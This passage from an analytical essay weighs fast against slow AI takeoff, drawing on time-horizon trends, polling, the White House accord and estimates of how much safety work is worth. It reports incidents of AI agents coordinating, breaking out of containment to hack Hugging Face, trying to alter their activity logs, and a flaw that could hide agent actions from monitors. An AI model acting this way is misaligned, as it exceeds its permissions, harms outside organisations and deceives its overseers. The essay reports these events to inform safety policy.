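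| Months after full automation | Pace compared with today |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 8 | 1.7 times |
| 12.5 | 2.9 times |
| 15 | 5 times |
| 17 | 10 times |

At the end, a year's worth of today's progress would take about five weeks. The middle of the table matters more for anyone hoping to react in time, because a government that waited until the pace had tripled would have used up its first year and would have four to five months before the pace more than tripled again.

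This might not happen. The 90% intervals for *r* extend below 1 in two of the three research areas, so the data are also compatible with progress that fades. The estimates come from years when computing power was growing fast, and some of the gains that researchers credit to better ideas may have depended on having more chips, which would make *r* look too high. The limited evidence on experiments also gives some reason for doubt. If experiments need to grow in proportion to the biggest training runs, an explosion driven by software alone looks impossible, but nobody has settled whether they do.

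Training time could also limit the pace of progress. The longest training runs now take three months or more. At ten times today's pace, researchers would make as much progress in three months as they now make in two and a half years. A company would have to train models faster, or keep improving the same one, to get near the last row of the table.

Chan and colleagues recommend preparing now partly because the evidence can't rule the possibility out. That is a reasonable basis for preparing, but the 17-month calculation is a weak forecast because it assumes complete automation and leaves out the shortage of computing power and the length of training runs.

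### How long people might see the danger clearly

METR's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that a model completes 50% of the time. It allows a rough estimate of the clear-sighted period, when people understand the danger and can still change the outcome. Suppose this period starts when AI can do 16-hour tasks and ends when it can do tasks that take a working month, or about 167 hours. These endpoints are guesses, because nobody knows what time horizon would mark the point of no return. The time horizon would double 3.4 times between 16 and 167 hours, and 5 times between 16 and 500 hours, or three working months.

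| Doubling time | From 16 hours to one working month | From 16 hours to three working months |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days (METR's trend since 2024) | 10 months | 14.5 months |
| 4 months | 13.5 months | 20 months |
| 7 months (METR's older trend) | 24 months | 35 months |

The legislature in the earlier example needed three years, so it would be too late in every case, though only narrowly in the last. A company that can retrain a model in a month could make ten attempts even in the shortest case.

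Some of this time may already have passed. In May 2026, METR estimated one system's time horizon at 16 hours or more, and by late November, over half of the ten months in the first row had passed. But METR warned at the time that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had, so the starting point could be wrong. Nor could an outsider tell from the same tests how far AI had advanced.

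METR has since added tasks that it estimates would take people far longer. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) present the new results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, and add in the rest of the title that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. This is a problem for anyone who planned to use the time horizon as a warning. Testing people on a month-long task takes a month for each person, so measurement gets slower and more expensive as the results become more urgently needed.

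The doublings may not be equally hard, either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes were all about equally difficult for AI. Going from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute ones therefore took only a little improvement, while another tenfold increase, from 30 minutes to 5 hours, was much harder. Above 30 minutes, difficulty rose fairly regularly with task length, so the doublings in the table should be similarly hard. But a trend that includes tasks under 30 minutes could make future doublings look quicker than they will be.

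*METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year*, a forum post on METR's figures, gives another reason to expect slower growth. It attributes the recent speed to reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its successes. Companies could quickly increase the computing power they used for this while it was a small share of their total. A company that uses 2% of its computing power for reinforcement learning can multiply that by ten and still have 80% left for everything else. Once the share reaches 40%, another tenfold increase would require more chips. The post forecast that this limit would slow progress in 2026 or 2027.

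AI's help with research, by contrast, speeds up progress. If the first doubling took four months and each later one took three-quarters as long as the one before, going from 16 hours to a working month would take 10 months instead of 13.5. Over so few doublings, a moderate acceleration changes the estimate less than starting from the wrong trend does.

Performance in real companies may also lag behind these tests. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares the forecasts with data that OpenAI and Google released about their own use of AI. He finds that AI completes much shorter tasks in real research work than the tests suggest. The length of task that AI could complete inside OpenAI with an 80% success rate also grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than an extrapolation of METR's chart predicted. Naam argues that this is because test designers need tasks with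 a clear right answer, whereas real work is messier.

If he is right, the clear-sighted period could last much longer than the table suggests. But the real-work data come from only two companies, and Anthropic, where METR found the speed-up, hasn't published data of the same quality. An AI can also be dangerous without being good at every kind of work. One that reliably breaks into computer systems but can't manage a research project would look unimpressive in Naam's data.

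### What people saw coming

A transformative capability counts as unforeseen if most actors, weighted by influence, think it very unlikely a year before it arrives. Many of the surprises of 2026 don't meet this definition, because people who got the date or rate wrong had still treated the development as possible.

The speed-up at Anthropic surprised many people. Zvi wrote in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a blog post on METR's findings, that he was surprised by how many. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected AI to speed up research by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, and METR's team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration. If AI accounts for about 0.7 of the extra speed, as METR's figures suggest, it contributed more than twice the increase at the top of Greenblatt's range.

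This was a large forecasting error, but people had foreseen that AI might accelerate AI research. In May, METR (2026) criticised Anthropic's February risk report for overlooking the chance that AI could speed up research substantially before fully automating it. OpenAI and Anthropic had also been telling the public that AI was accelerating their work. And a company that improves its models twice as fast as before hasn't yet produced a transformative capability.

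How accurate *AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, has been so far depends on the measure. Zvi judges that AI research is speeding up several months ahead of the scenario's schedule. Naam finds that AI inside OpenAI is falling further behind the scenario in the length of real tasks it can do. They could both be right, since Zvi is measuring how fast a company improves its models and Naam is measuring what the models can do unaided at work. If so, the scenario was right that AI would accelerate AI research early, but wrong about how independent AI would have to be first. People watching for the scenario's independent AI researcher could have missed the acceleration.

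A vague forecast is hard to prove wrong, but it gives little warning. *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, a pilot study by METR, said that on recent trends AI might match human researchers on months-long projects "in under a decade". Chan and colleagues mention extrapolations that would put this in mid-2028. If it happens then, the first forecast will have been correct, but it would have given a minister no reason to act this year rather than in 2031.

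Broader surveys show that expectations have moved quickly. Between 2022 and 2023, AI researchers brought forward their median date for machines that outperform people at every task by 13 years, and their date for the full automation of labor by 48 years. On Metaculus, a public forecasting site, estimates for general AI fell from about 50 years away to about five. Sarma and colleagues think it is meaningful that forecasts made with several different methods moved in the same direction. But they also point out that very few of these forecasts have come due, so nobody can say how accurate the forecasters are. Researchers who move a date by 13 years in one year probably didn't expect what happened that year, though they may also have overreacted to it.

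The most alarming surprise came in July 2026. OpenAI had given about 1,200 of its AI agents hacking tests to complete separately. According to Chan and colleagues, the agents set up a makeshift message board, coordinated through it, got onto the internet without permission and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They also tried to alter the records of what they had done.

OpenAI hadn't planned for its agents to cooperate, but this event doesn't clearly count as an unforeseen transformative capability. The idea that AI could hack was already familiar, which is why OpenAI was testing for it. The agents' behavior showed that a known danger could take a form the test's designers had failed to prevent. It also let people see that form much more clearly while they could still respond, which is what a slow takeoff is supposed to allow.

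The definition will be harder to apply if AI learns to run months-long research projects on its own. Suppose this happens in mid-2028. The heads of some leading AI companies, who expect human-level AI within one to four years, would have regarded it as likely. But the median researcher in the large survey put human-level machines at 2047, and the executives in the business survey expected almost no change in their firms. Whether the capability had been foreseen would then depend on whose beliefs matter most. It would count as foreseen if the AI companies hold nearly all the influence over what happens next. If ministers and other business leaders have as much influence, they would also need to have stopped thinking it very unlikely by mid-2027.

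The executives' answers don't show what they believe about this. An executive who expects AI to add 0.8% to output may think such a system is decades away, or that it is coming soon but her firm will take years to find a use for it.

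## Whether public and government attention has turned into safety work

Cotton-Barratt and Ord expected that in a slow takeoff, more people would see that advanced AI was close and start working to make it safe. For that to happen, people have to notice the danger, then commit money or make rules, and those commitments have to reduce the danger. Opinion polls can measure only the first step. If 70% of voters fear AI but nobody acts on it, there will still be few people working on safety.

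### Most Americans worry about AI, but few put it first

Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, asks people every year whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited. McClain and Park (2026), in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, report that the share who said yes rose from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023, when ChatGPT was becoming widely known. It has stayed between 50% and 52% since then, although AI has become far more capable.

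Although the total was steady, the share rose from 42% in 2023 to 55% in 2026 among adults under 30 and fell from 59% to 47% among those aged 50 to 64.

Gallup (2026) found that the share of Americans who thought AI did more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then rose to 39% in 2026. The latest rise returned concern to roughly its 2023 level, so looking only at the last year would give the misleading impression that alarm was spreading quickly.

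Pew carried out its 2026 survey in June, before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, so it can't show whether the incident changed people's minds. A Reuters/Ipsos poll allows a rough comparison. CNA's *Most US voters say Trump, Congress don't take AI risks seriously* reports that 62% of voters said in early October 2026 that AI could get out of control and put humanity's future at risk, about the same share as in August 2025.

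YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) gives a different impression. An earlier YouGov poll also found more people worried about AI ending the human race than in March 2025. The incident may therefore have raised concern, but not by enough for every pollster to detect it.

The share of people who seem to fear extinction depends heavily on the question. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73% were concerned that AI might threaten human survival. When an ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll asked people to rate several risks, 33% rated the risk of extinction high (The Pulse of NH, *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*). In Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026), 27% of voters thought extinction was likely. These answers are compatible,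 because a person who thinks there is a 5% chance that AI will kill everyone could sensibly be concerned about it and still call it unlikely.

Voters in Jain's poll also named their two most important issues, and only 6% included AI. A quarter of all voters thought extinction was likely but didn't list AI. That leaves about 2% who thought extinction was likely and did list AI, or roughly one in fourteen of those who expected extinction. So voters who thought AI would probably end humanity were hardly more likely than other voters to make it a priority.

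Jain's poll took place before the July incident, but AI didn't rank high after it either. In Pew Research Center's *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (2026), 44% of registered voters said AI was very important to their vote in the November congressional elections. AI ranked 11th out of 16 issues, just behind gun policy and far behind the economy at 84%. Pew's figure is much higher than Jain's 6% mainly because voters could call any number of issues "very important".

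One reason for the low ranking may be that many people find AI useful. In the ABC poll, 57% said AI was bad for society, but half said it was good for them personally. Another reason may be that people don't think they can do anything about AI. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver interviewed for *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (Los Angeles Times, 2026), brought up the *Terminator* films, but his main worry was losing his job. "I really don't have anything I can do to control it," he said. He is only one person, but feeling powerless would explain why someone might expect a disaster and still vote based on food prices.

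The dangers that people rate highest are more familiar than extinction. In the ABC poll, 73% saw a high risk of AI hacking into secure computer systems and 65% saw a high risk of it eliminating many jobs, about twice the share who saw a high risk of extinction. A computer scientist at Quinnipiac said that Americans worry much more about people using AI to harm others than about AI itself becoming a threat. Much of the pressure on politicians is therefore about problems other than losing control of AI.

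Public attention to AI is also about data centers. Pew found that 61% of voters dislike politicians who support data centers in their area, and 8% like them. A candidate could respond by promising to keep a data center out of town, without having any policy on what companies do with the ones they already have.

### Officials have noticed too

A few well-placed officials could matter more than millions of worried voters. In 2025, European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen said that when the EU negotiated its current budget, it expected AI to approach human reasoning only around 2050. "Now we expect this to happen already next year," she said.

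Negele, Juijn and colleagues (2025), in *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI*, quote this speech but conclude that Europe has "limited strategic awareness" of progress in the most advanced AI, meaning that European and national institutions have limited ability to monitor what AI developers are doing. A leader can expect human-level AI next year and have no one who could tell her whether it has arrived. Europe also hosts only 5% of the world's AI computing infrastructure, and its AI companies are 6 to 12 months behind the leaders, so much of what its officials need to know about happens elsewhere.

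The paper found European policy fragmented and too small for the disruption that AI might cause. Its main recommendation was that von der Leyen commission a report on how to prepare. This is a modest first step, given that she expects such a large change within a year. The paper reviewed evidence only up to November 2025, so it can't show whether the events of 2026 made officials better informed.

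The American government noticed at least part of the danger before the July incident, so ignorance alone can't explain its later reluctance to regulate. In June, President Trump ordered a voluntary system that would let the government examine the most advanced models before their release. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), a law firm's summary of federal policy, says the order seemed to be a response to the risk that such models could be used for cyberattacks.

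### From the July incident to the White House accord

After the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI began a broad review of what its agents had done elsewhere. It has since told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity linked to those agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The problem seems to have extended well beyond Hugging Face, and OpenAI appears to have discovered its extent only because a highly visible case prompted it to look.

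OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their training over the summer. Employees of AI companies called for a slower pace in a letter titled "Pacing the Frontier", and in September Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, published an essay asking for an extra year or two. The Los Angeles Times described the heads of AI companies as wanting a slowdown so government regulation could catch up. This was unusual because companies rarely ask for limits on their main product.

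OpenAI paused again in September, stopping training of its most capable models after one of its research models gained limited access to the internet without permission. The company had teams of AI agents try to escape from its restricted research environments, and fixed the previously unknown flaws they found. The pause lasted 11 days, according to the Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, and training resumed on 1 October.

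OpenAI's eleven-day pause was very short compared with what Amodei asked for. OpenAI would need 33 such pauses to gain a year, and its rivals would have to stop as well. But length is a poor measure of a pause's value. OpenAI used this one to find and repair faults, which may have done more good than a longer pause spent only waiting.

On 29 September, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026), another law firm's summary, lists the four layers of control they agreed to:

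1. Monitoring of models during training and deployment, so that they don't hack into systems or help with biological or chemical threats.
2. An internal team that checks whether the monitoring works and fixes any problems.
3. An outside auditor that assesses the same controls independently.
4. An independent committee of the board that reads the auditors' reports and makes the company act on them.

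The accord is one page long and states no consequences for a company that ignores it. Trump called it "morally binding". Each company hires its own auditor, and a committee of its own board is supposed to enforce repairs. An auditor who found a serious fault the week before a product launch would have to persuade people who expect to profit from the launch.

Trump issued two executive orders the same day. One directed federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", and the other expanded a website for government services. In early October he created the Super Intelligence Force, a task force to coordinate policy and report within 120 days on AI's risks and opportunities. Its stated aim was to keep America ahead in AI.

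The accord became somewhat more definite on 3 December, when officials met the companies to discuss how to carry it out. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies agreed to form internal teams and hire auditors by 31 December, and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027. They would "aim" to have their board committees meet by the January date.

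### Promises and enforceable rules

These responses differ in whether anyone can enforce them.

| Response | Who has to act | Can anyone enforce it? |
|---|---|---|
| September training pause | OpenAI | No, OpenAI chose when to start again |
| White House accord | The six companies | No, it states no consequences |
| Order on "super intelligence" | Federal agencies | Yes, but it only changes what they call AI |
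| Investigation by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | The companies under investigation | Yes, under existing law |
| New federal safety law | Nobody yet | Congress hadn't agreed on one by October |

The FTC, which protects consumers and competition, has more power over the companies than the accord does. Baker Botts expects the FTC's investigation to compel executives to testify and hand over documents. But the investigation covers unfair or deceptive practices and risks to consumers. The FTC could punish a company for misleading customers about safety, but it may be able to do little about a company that honestly describes a dangerous project.

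The accord does have the advantage of being faster than a law. The EU's AI Act took more than three years to pass, as Centre for Future Generations' *The closing window for AI governance* points out, while the American companies should have minimum standards about 200 days after the July incident. But if the length of tasks that AI can do keeps doubling every 89 days, it will grow almost fivefold in those 200 days. With a doubling time of four months, it will roughly triple.

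The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, also warned that the AI Act might be premature, because it could commit institutions to an approach that doesn't suit the AI that arrives. Voluntary standards are easier to revise, which is useful while people are still learning what the dangers are, but it also lets a company revise them because they have become inconvenient.

### Why the government refused to go further

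Voters seem willing to accept stricter rules. The Los Angeles Times article reports that 64% of Americans think AI is developing too fast, and that about eight in ten say it is extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. In the Quinnipiac poll, 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 80% of Democrats and 61% of Republicans supported stricter regulation.

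Trump has nevertheless vowed never to "stifle" AI, and he has called warnings about it a "hoax". He mainly argues that China would gain an advantage if American companies slowed down. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reports that the vice president also praised the administration for preferring to work with AI companies instead of regulating them.

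Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the FTC, has warned that companies could use fears about safety to lobby for rules that keep out competitors. The leading companies already have large legal and security departments, so a rule that costs each developer $50 million a year would barely affect them but could ruin a start-up. This is a good reason to look closely at rules that the leading companies propose, and perhaps to exempt small developers, but a weaker reason to have no binding rules for the companies that train the largest models.

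Competition with China is a stronger argument against a long pause than against an audit. If the United States paused for a year and China didn't, China could catch up or overtake it. An outside audit of a model's controls might take a few weeks and wouldn't require training to stop. Someone who takes the race with China seriously could still support mandatory audits, especially if the audits also made it harder for a rival to steal or sabotage a model.

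The government may be able to resist majorities as large as 86% because, the polls suggest, almost all of these people choose how to vote for other reasons. The Los Angeles Times also reported that few Americans think either major party is better at handling AI, so neither party is likely to see the issue as a reliable source of votes. This could change quickly after a disaster, or if AI began to take many people's jobs. The Centre for Future Generations expects that serious international cooperation may become possible only after incidents bad enough to force leaders to act. The July incident led to promises within the United States, but not to a federal law.

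### Whether the danger has gone down

The clearest benefit so far is in containment, which means keeping AI systems within the computers and tasks people have assigned them. OpenAI found and fixed several flaws during its September pause. METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI, found more in a pilot review of the company's internal systems, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring.

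OpenAI told the reviewers that it had patched all the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but the reviewers said in October that they hadn't verified this. Even if every patch works, the patches may protect people only from the kinds of escape that somebody has already thought to test. The accord is limited in a similar way, because its promise to stop models from entering other systems addresses what happened in July but not any other faults that training might have taught a model to hide.

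It is much harder to tell whether safety work as a whole has grown. The Centre for Future Generations claimed in 2025 that AI development was outpacing the growth of any comparable safety discipline, but it gave no count of researchers or money. A good test would need both figures for every year, using the same definition of safety work. Without a consistent definition, a company could appear to double its safety staff by moving its customer-fraud team into the safety department.

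The table shows how fast the field would have to grow to match Cotton-Barratt and Ord's expectation of "hundreds of times" as much work, taken here as a 200-fold increase.

| Time taken to grow 200-fold | Growth needed every year |
|---|---|
| 10 years | 1.7-fold |
| 5 years | 2.9-fold |
| 2 years | 14-fold |

To get there in five years, safety work would have to grow almost as fast as revenue at the leading AI companies in 2024, when it rose 3.2-fold. Revenue can grow that quickly because a company can sell the same model to a million more customers, but a research field has to find and train people, and experienced researchers can supervise only so many new ones at a time. If each supervisor can train two people a year, and those people need two years before they can train others, the field can't grow 14-fold in a year, however much money it has.

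AI could remove this limit by doing the research itself. A hundred researchers who each direct AI agents might produce as much as thousands do now, an increase that wouldn't show up in a count of people. Counting AI agents instead could overstate the increase, since a thousand copies of a model that all overlook the same fault may be little better than one.

Growth in safety work also has to be compared with growth in AI. Suppose a company spends $10 billion a year on AI, including $200 million on safety. Two years later it spends $100 billion, including $1 billion on safety. Its safety budget is five times as large, but safety's share of spending has fallen from 2% to 1%.

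Whether this company has become safer depends on the kind of safety problem. If researchers need to discover one general method for checking an AI's goals, total funding matters most, and five times as much money is a large improvement. If every new model needs its own inspection and the company now trains ten times as many models, each one gets half as much attention as before. Containment looks more like the second case, because every new computer system and every new ability gives an AI another possible way to escape.

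### How attention can shorten the time available

Davidson's 2023 takeoff model includes a way for attention to AI to do harm. In the model, impressive AI attracts investors, who pay for larger training runs. These produce better AI sooner, leaving people less time to prepare.

Davidson gives this change a date, the "wakeup time". Before it, only a few risk-tolerant investors will pay for very large training runs, and computing power grows at its existing rate. Afterwards, everyone realises that AI is important, and investment grows much faster. To estimate the new rate, he looks at wartime munitions spending and the fastest past growth of the chip industry.

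He guessed that the wakeup would come around 2034. A 2023 Astral Codex Ten essay said this already looked far too late, but that the wakeup might not have happened yet, since investors hadn't put AI on anything like a wartime footing. The essay also notes that the model uses a single date for convenience, and that investors actually wake up gradually.

The table gives a rough calculation of how much this could matter. Davidson measures progress in "effective compute", computing power adjusted for improvements in algorithms. He puts the most weight on an AI needing around 10,000 times as much of it to do all human jobs as to do 20% of them. According to the Centre for Future Generations, the computing power used for training has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, and algorithms have become about three times as efficient each year. The table takes fourfold yearly growth in computing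 power as the existing trend and assumes that if spending stopped growing, cheaper chips alone would still raise computing power by 40% a year.

| Spending on training | Yearly growth of computing power | Time from 20% of jobs to all jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Stops growing | 1.4-fold | 6.4 years |
| Keeps to the existing trend | 4-fold | 3.7 years |
| Speeds up after the wakeup | 8-fold | 2.9 years |

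These times leave out any help that AI gives to AI research, so the real ones could be much shorter. They also depend on a very uncertain gap, which Davidson puts between a factor of ten and a factor of a billion. At the existing trend, closing it would take from 11 months to more than eight years.

The largest difference in the table is between the first two rows. Keeping computing power on trend already requires enormous enthusiasm from investors, because if chips improve by 40% a year, spending on the largest training runs has to almost triple every year. A company that spends $1 billion on a training run this year would have to spend about $23 billion three years from now. So investors' attention could be shortening takeoff even if a chart of computing power shows no sudden jump, since the line would have started to flatten without it.

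This makes recent investment hard to interpret. Negele and colleagues describe three positions. Some people think the rapid growth in AI spending is mostly hype and has created a financial bubble. Others reply that AI's abilities and AI companies' revenue are also growing quickly. A third group thinks the bubble could burst and AI could still transform society soon afterwards, as the internet did after the dotcom crash.

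A crash would bring conditions closer to those in the first row of the table and give people more time. But AI companies also pay for safety research, and a company that is running out of money may cut that research before the work that brings in customers.

Governments can have the same effect as investors. An official who realises how powerful AI could become may decide that her country needs more of it. Trump's new task force is meant to cover AI's risks in its report, but its stated purpose is to keep America in the lead. Negele and colleagues think rival superpowers are already coming to treat AI as a strategic priority because of the power shifts expected from it. Their policy options for Europe include strengthening its position in the AI industry and making the world more stable, but the first could make the second harder.

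Some kinds of public attention could instead slow AI development. If local opposition blocked enough data centers, computing power would grow more slowly and people would gain time, even if residents cared only about noise and electricity bills. But companies might build elsewhere, and data centers in countries with weaker rules could be harder to inspect.

### When the extra help is worth the lost time

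Suppose people would understand the danger throughout the period in the table. Without much attention from investors or anyone else, the period lasts 6.4 years, and 1,000 safety researchers do 6,400 researcher-years of work. With attention, it lasts 3.7 years, and the total falls to 3,700 if there are still only 1,000 researchers but rises to about 11,100 if attention triples their number.

Attention increases the total amount of safety research if it raises the number of safety researchers by more than about 73%. This isn't a demanding condition, so someone who cares only about the amount of research should probably welcome the attention.

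Having 3.7 years instead of 6.4 is worse for someone who wants to pass a law. If a legislature needs three years to pass a law, 6.4 years is enough time to pass one, watch how companies respond, and then pass a better one. With 3.7 years, it has time to pass only one, which leaves about eight months to enforce it.

Investors and the public may also start paying attention at different times. Investors respond to products that make money, so they may take notice years before an accident alarms the public. Most of the acceleration would then happen before the public alarm. People who joined safety work after it would have less time to use what they learned, and would have to deal with much larger companies.

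### What evidence would separate the two effects

The most useful data would show when spending on safety and spending on AI changed, and by how much. An event like the July break-in shows people that AI is dangerous without making it a better product, whereas a popular new model mainly shows investors that AI can make money. If companies spent more on safety after incidents, and their plans for larger training runs stayed the same or shrank, public alarm would probably be helping. If both kinds of spending rose sharply after an incident, people might mainly have learned how powerful AI had become.

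Researchers would also need an estimate of what investors would have done otherwise. They could record forecasts of next year's training budgets just before a major product release or incident, then compare them with what companies actually spent. This would be imperfect because companies plan data centers years ahead, so an event may not affect construction until long afterwards.

The accord could be used to test whether promises change what companies do. Baker Botts notes that some commentators doubt whether the accord's controls are clear or strict enough, and that the controls don't appear to apply to the rest of the industry. If outside testers found that models from the six companies that signed became harder to misuse or escaped less often, while models from similar companies that hadn't signed stayed the same, the accord might deserve some credit. If both groups improved equally,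 the cause would more likely be better techniques or customers' demands. The comparison would be imperfect because the companies that signed are among the largest.

The first auditors' reports could provide more direct evidence. If an auditor found a serious fault in 2027 and the company postponed a release until it was fixed, the promise would have changed an important decision. A report of no faults would be much harder to interpret, unless the company let independent researchers test the same model and publish their results.

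## How to weigh fast and slow scenarios against each other

The engineer has to decide how to spend her year before any auditor reports under the accord. She can compare fast and slow takeoffs by estimating four things for each: its probability (*p*), its affectability (*a*), the value of the future if people avert the danger (*V*), and the total work that people will do on it by default (*W*). With the logarithmic returns used earlier for the neglect argument, an extra researcher-year adds less as the total grows, so:

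value of one more researcher-year is proportional to *p* × *a* × *V* ÷ *W*

### The break-even ratio

It follows that an extra year does more good on a fast takeoff when:

*W*(slow) ÷ *W*(fast) > (*p* × *a* × *V* for slow) ÷ (*p* × *a* × *V* for fast)

The right-hand side is the break-even ratio. This is how many times as much work the slow takeoff must attract before the engineer should choose the fast one. The numbers in this table are invented.

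| | Fast takeoff | Slow takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Affectability (slow = 1) | 0.3 | 1 |
| Value of the future (fast = 1) | 1 | 1 |
| The three multiplied together | 0.09 | 0.7 |

Dividing 0.7 by 0.09 gives a break-even ratio of 7.8. If the future after a slow takeoff were worth 1.4 times as much, perhaps because governments had time to stop anyone from seizing power, the ratio would rise to 10.9.

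In the earlier example, people did 100 times as much work in the slow takeoff, so the engineer's year would do almost 13 times as much good in the fast one. But Cotton-Barratt's median estimate, which compared early and late AI, was only ten times as much work. At that ratio, the year would do less than 30% more good in the fast takeoff if the two futures are equally valuable, and less good there than in the slow one if the slow future is worth 1.4 times as much. If takeoff is twenty years away and the ratio shrinks to less than six, the year would do more good in the slow takeoff under either assumption.

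To see which guess deserves the most care, she can change one at a time and keep the others as they were.

| Input | Range tried | Break-even ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of a fast takeoff | 50% down to 10% | 3.3 to 30 |
| Affectability of a fast takeoff (slow = 1) | 1 down to 0.01 | 2.3 to 233 |
| Value of the future after a slow takeoff (fast = 1) | 0.75 up to 1.54 | 5.8 to 12 |

The answer depends most on affectability. At the low figure of 0.01, the engineer's one-in-a-hundred chance of helping in the earlier example, even a hundredfold difference in default work doesn't justify choosing the fast takeoff. The default-work ratio is about as uncertain, with guesses ranging from 1.4 to "hundreds". The engineer would therefore learn more by asking an AI company whether it would use her method than by refining her estimate of how good the future will be.

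She should also be careful about averaging. Suppose she thinks people will do either 10 or 100 times as much work in the slow takeoff, with equal probability. The value of a year's work depends on 1 ÷ *W*, so she should average 1/10 and 1/100 and then invert the result, which gives about 18. Dividing 18 by 7.8 shows that her year would do a little over twice as much good in the fast takeoff. If she used 55, the ordinary average of 10 and 100, she would wrongly conclude that it would do seven times as much.

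### Forethought's estimates for early and late AI

In January 2026, Forethought made a more detailed comparison in the research note on short timelines by Mia Taylor and William MacAskill. The note compares three cases, in which AI research is fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. It doesn't compare takeoff speeds, but Taylor and MacAskill expect a later arrival to bring a slower takeoff.

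They distinguish work against AI takeover from work that improves the future if no takeover happens, for example by preventing a coup carried out with AI. The leverage of work against takeover depends partly on how good that future would be. The value of the other work is the improvement multiplied by the chance that no takeover happens.

For the first kind, Taylor and MacAskill needed to estimate how good the future would be. They assumed that nearly all of its expected value comes from the chance of a future close to the best possible, and split that chance into four steps. Each probability in the table is for the case where AI hasn't taken over and the steps above it have gone well. Taylor's figure comes first and MacAskill's second.

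| Step | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 20 people don't end up controlling nearly everything | 76% / 80.1% | 80% / 86.5% | 75% / 80.1% |
| No other catastrophe, such as a great-power war or an engineered pandemic | 97% / 98.5% | 96% / 97% | 95% / 95.5% |
| Enough people with good enough values have power | 57% / 16% | 65% / 19.5% | 55% / 13.7% |
| People reflect well on their values and make good bargains with each other | 50% / 34.5% | 55% / 41.6% | 40% / 40.1% |
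| Value of the future, as the note gives it | 0.21 / 0.044 | 0.27 / 0.068 | 0.14 / 0.043 |

Taylor's 2045 figures multiply to 0.16, so the 0.14 in the note looks like a slip. It doesn't affect the comparison between 2027 and 2035. The future is worth 1.29 times as much in the 2035 case by Taylor's estimates and 1.54 times as much by MacAskill's. If the engineer could cut takeover risk by 1 percentage point in the 2035 case, she would have to cut it by more than 1.29 points (Taylor) or 1.54 points (MacAskill) in the 2027 case to do more good there.

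MacAskill is far more pessimistic than Taylor about the future in every case, mainly because he thinks it much less likely that people with good enough values will have power. This makes little difference to the choice between dates, because being equally pessimistic about all three dates leaves the ratios unchanged.

Taylor and MacAskill warn that the numbers could easily change. They initially expected the future to look better in the later cases. After making the estimates, they thought a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could have ranked 2027 first. They consider the method more important than the figures.

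The figures also depend on what counts as a good future. Someone who would accept any future that avoids a tiny dictatorship and other catastrophes needs only the first two rows. On those rows alone, the advantage of 2035 over 2027 shrinks to 4% for Taylor and 6% for MacAskill. The rest comes from the last two rows. Taylor calls her numbers there guesses whose reasoning she can't spell out, and MacAskill says he is particularly unsure about the last row.

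### Separating takeoff speed from the date

Ratios between dates can't be used directly to compare takeoff speeds, because much else changes between 2027 and 2045. Taylor's reasoning about concentrated power shows how these other changes mix with the effect of speed. For 2027, she gives the United States an 85% chance of gaining a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead big enough to dominate everyone else, and China a 10% chance. She puts the risk of a coup at 22% if the United States dominates, and the risk of extreme concentration of power at about 50% if China does. Weighted by each country's chance of dominating, these risks add up to about 24%, which leaves the 76% in the table.

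She expects a slower takeoff and a better-prepared world to reduce the risk of an American coup to 10% by 2035, but she also expects China's chance of dominating to rise to 30%, which cancels most of the benefit. If the coup risk fell to 10% while the date stayed at 2027, the first row would rise from 76% to about 86%, making the future about 13% more valuable. This figure is more useful for comparing takeoff speeds, though it covers only one row and attributes the entire drop in risk to a slower takeoff.

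One reader objected to the claim about China, asking why the United States should lose its lead if the intelligence explosion comes later, and whether this was just an assumption that its luck would run out. The note does give reasons. Chinese companies would have more time to catch up, and China would have more time to make its own advanced chips. A later intelligence explosion is also more likely to depend on building chips quickly, and China may be better at expanding its factories. These reasons support raising China's chances, but they don't show that the chances should go from 10% to 30% and then 50%.

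If China's chance stayed at 10% and the United States gained what China lost, the chance of avoiding extreme concentration of power in Taylor's first row would rise to about 87% for 2035 and 90% for 2045. With her other rows unchanged, the future would be worth 0.30 in the 2035 case and 0.19 in the 2045 case. The objection therefore changes the size of the gaps, but 2035 would still be the best case and 2045 the worst. This correction is probably too small, because worries about China also lower some of the figures in the other rows.

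### Different advice for researchers and funders

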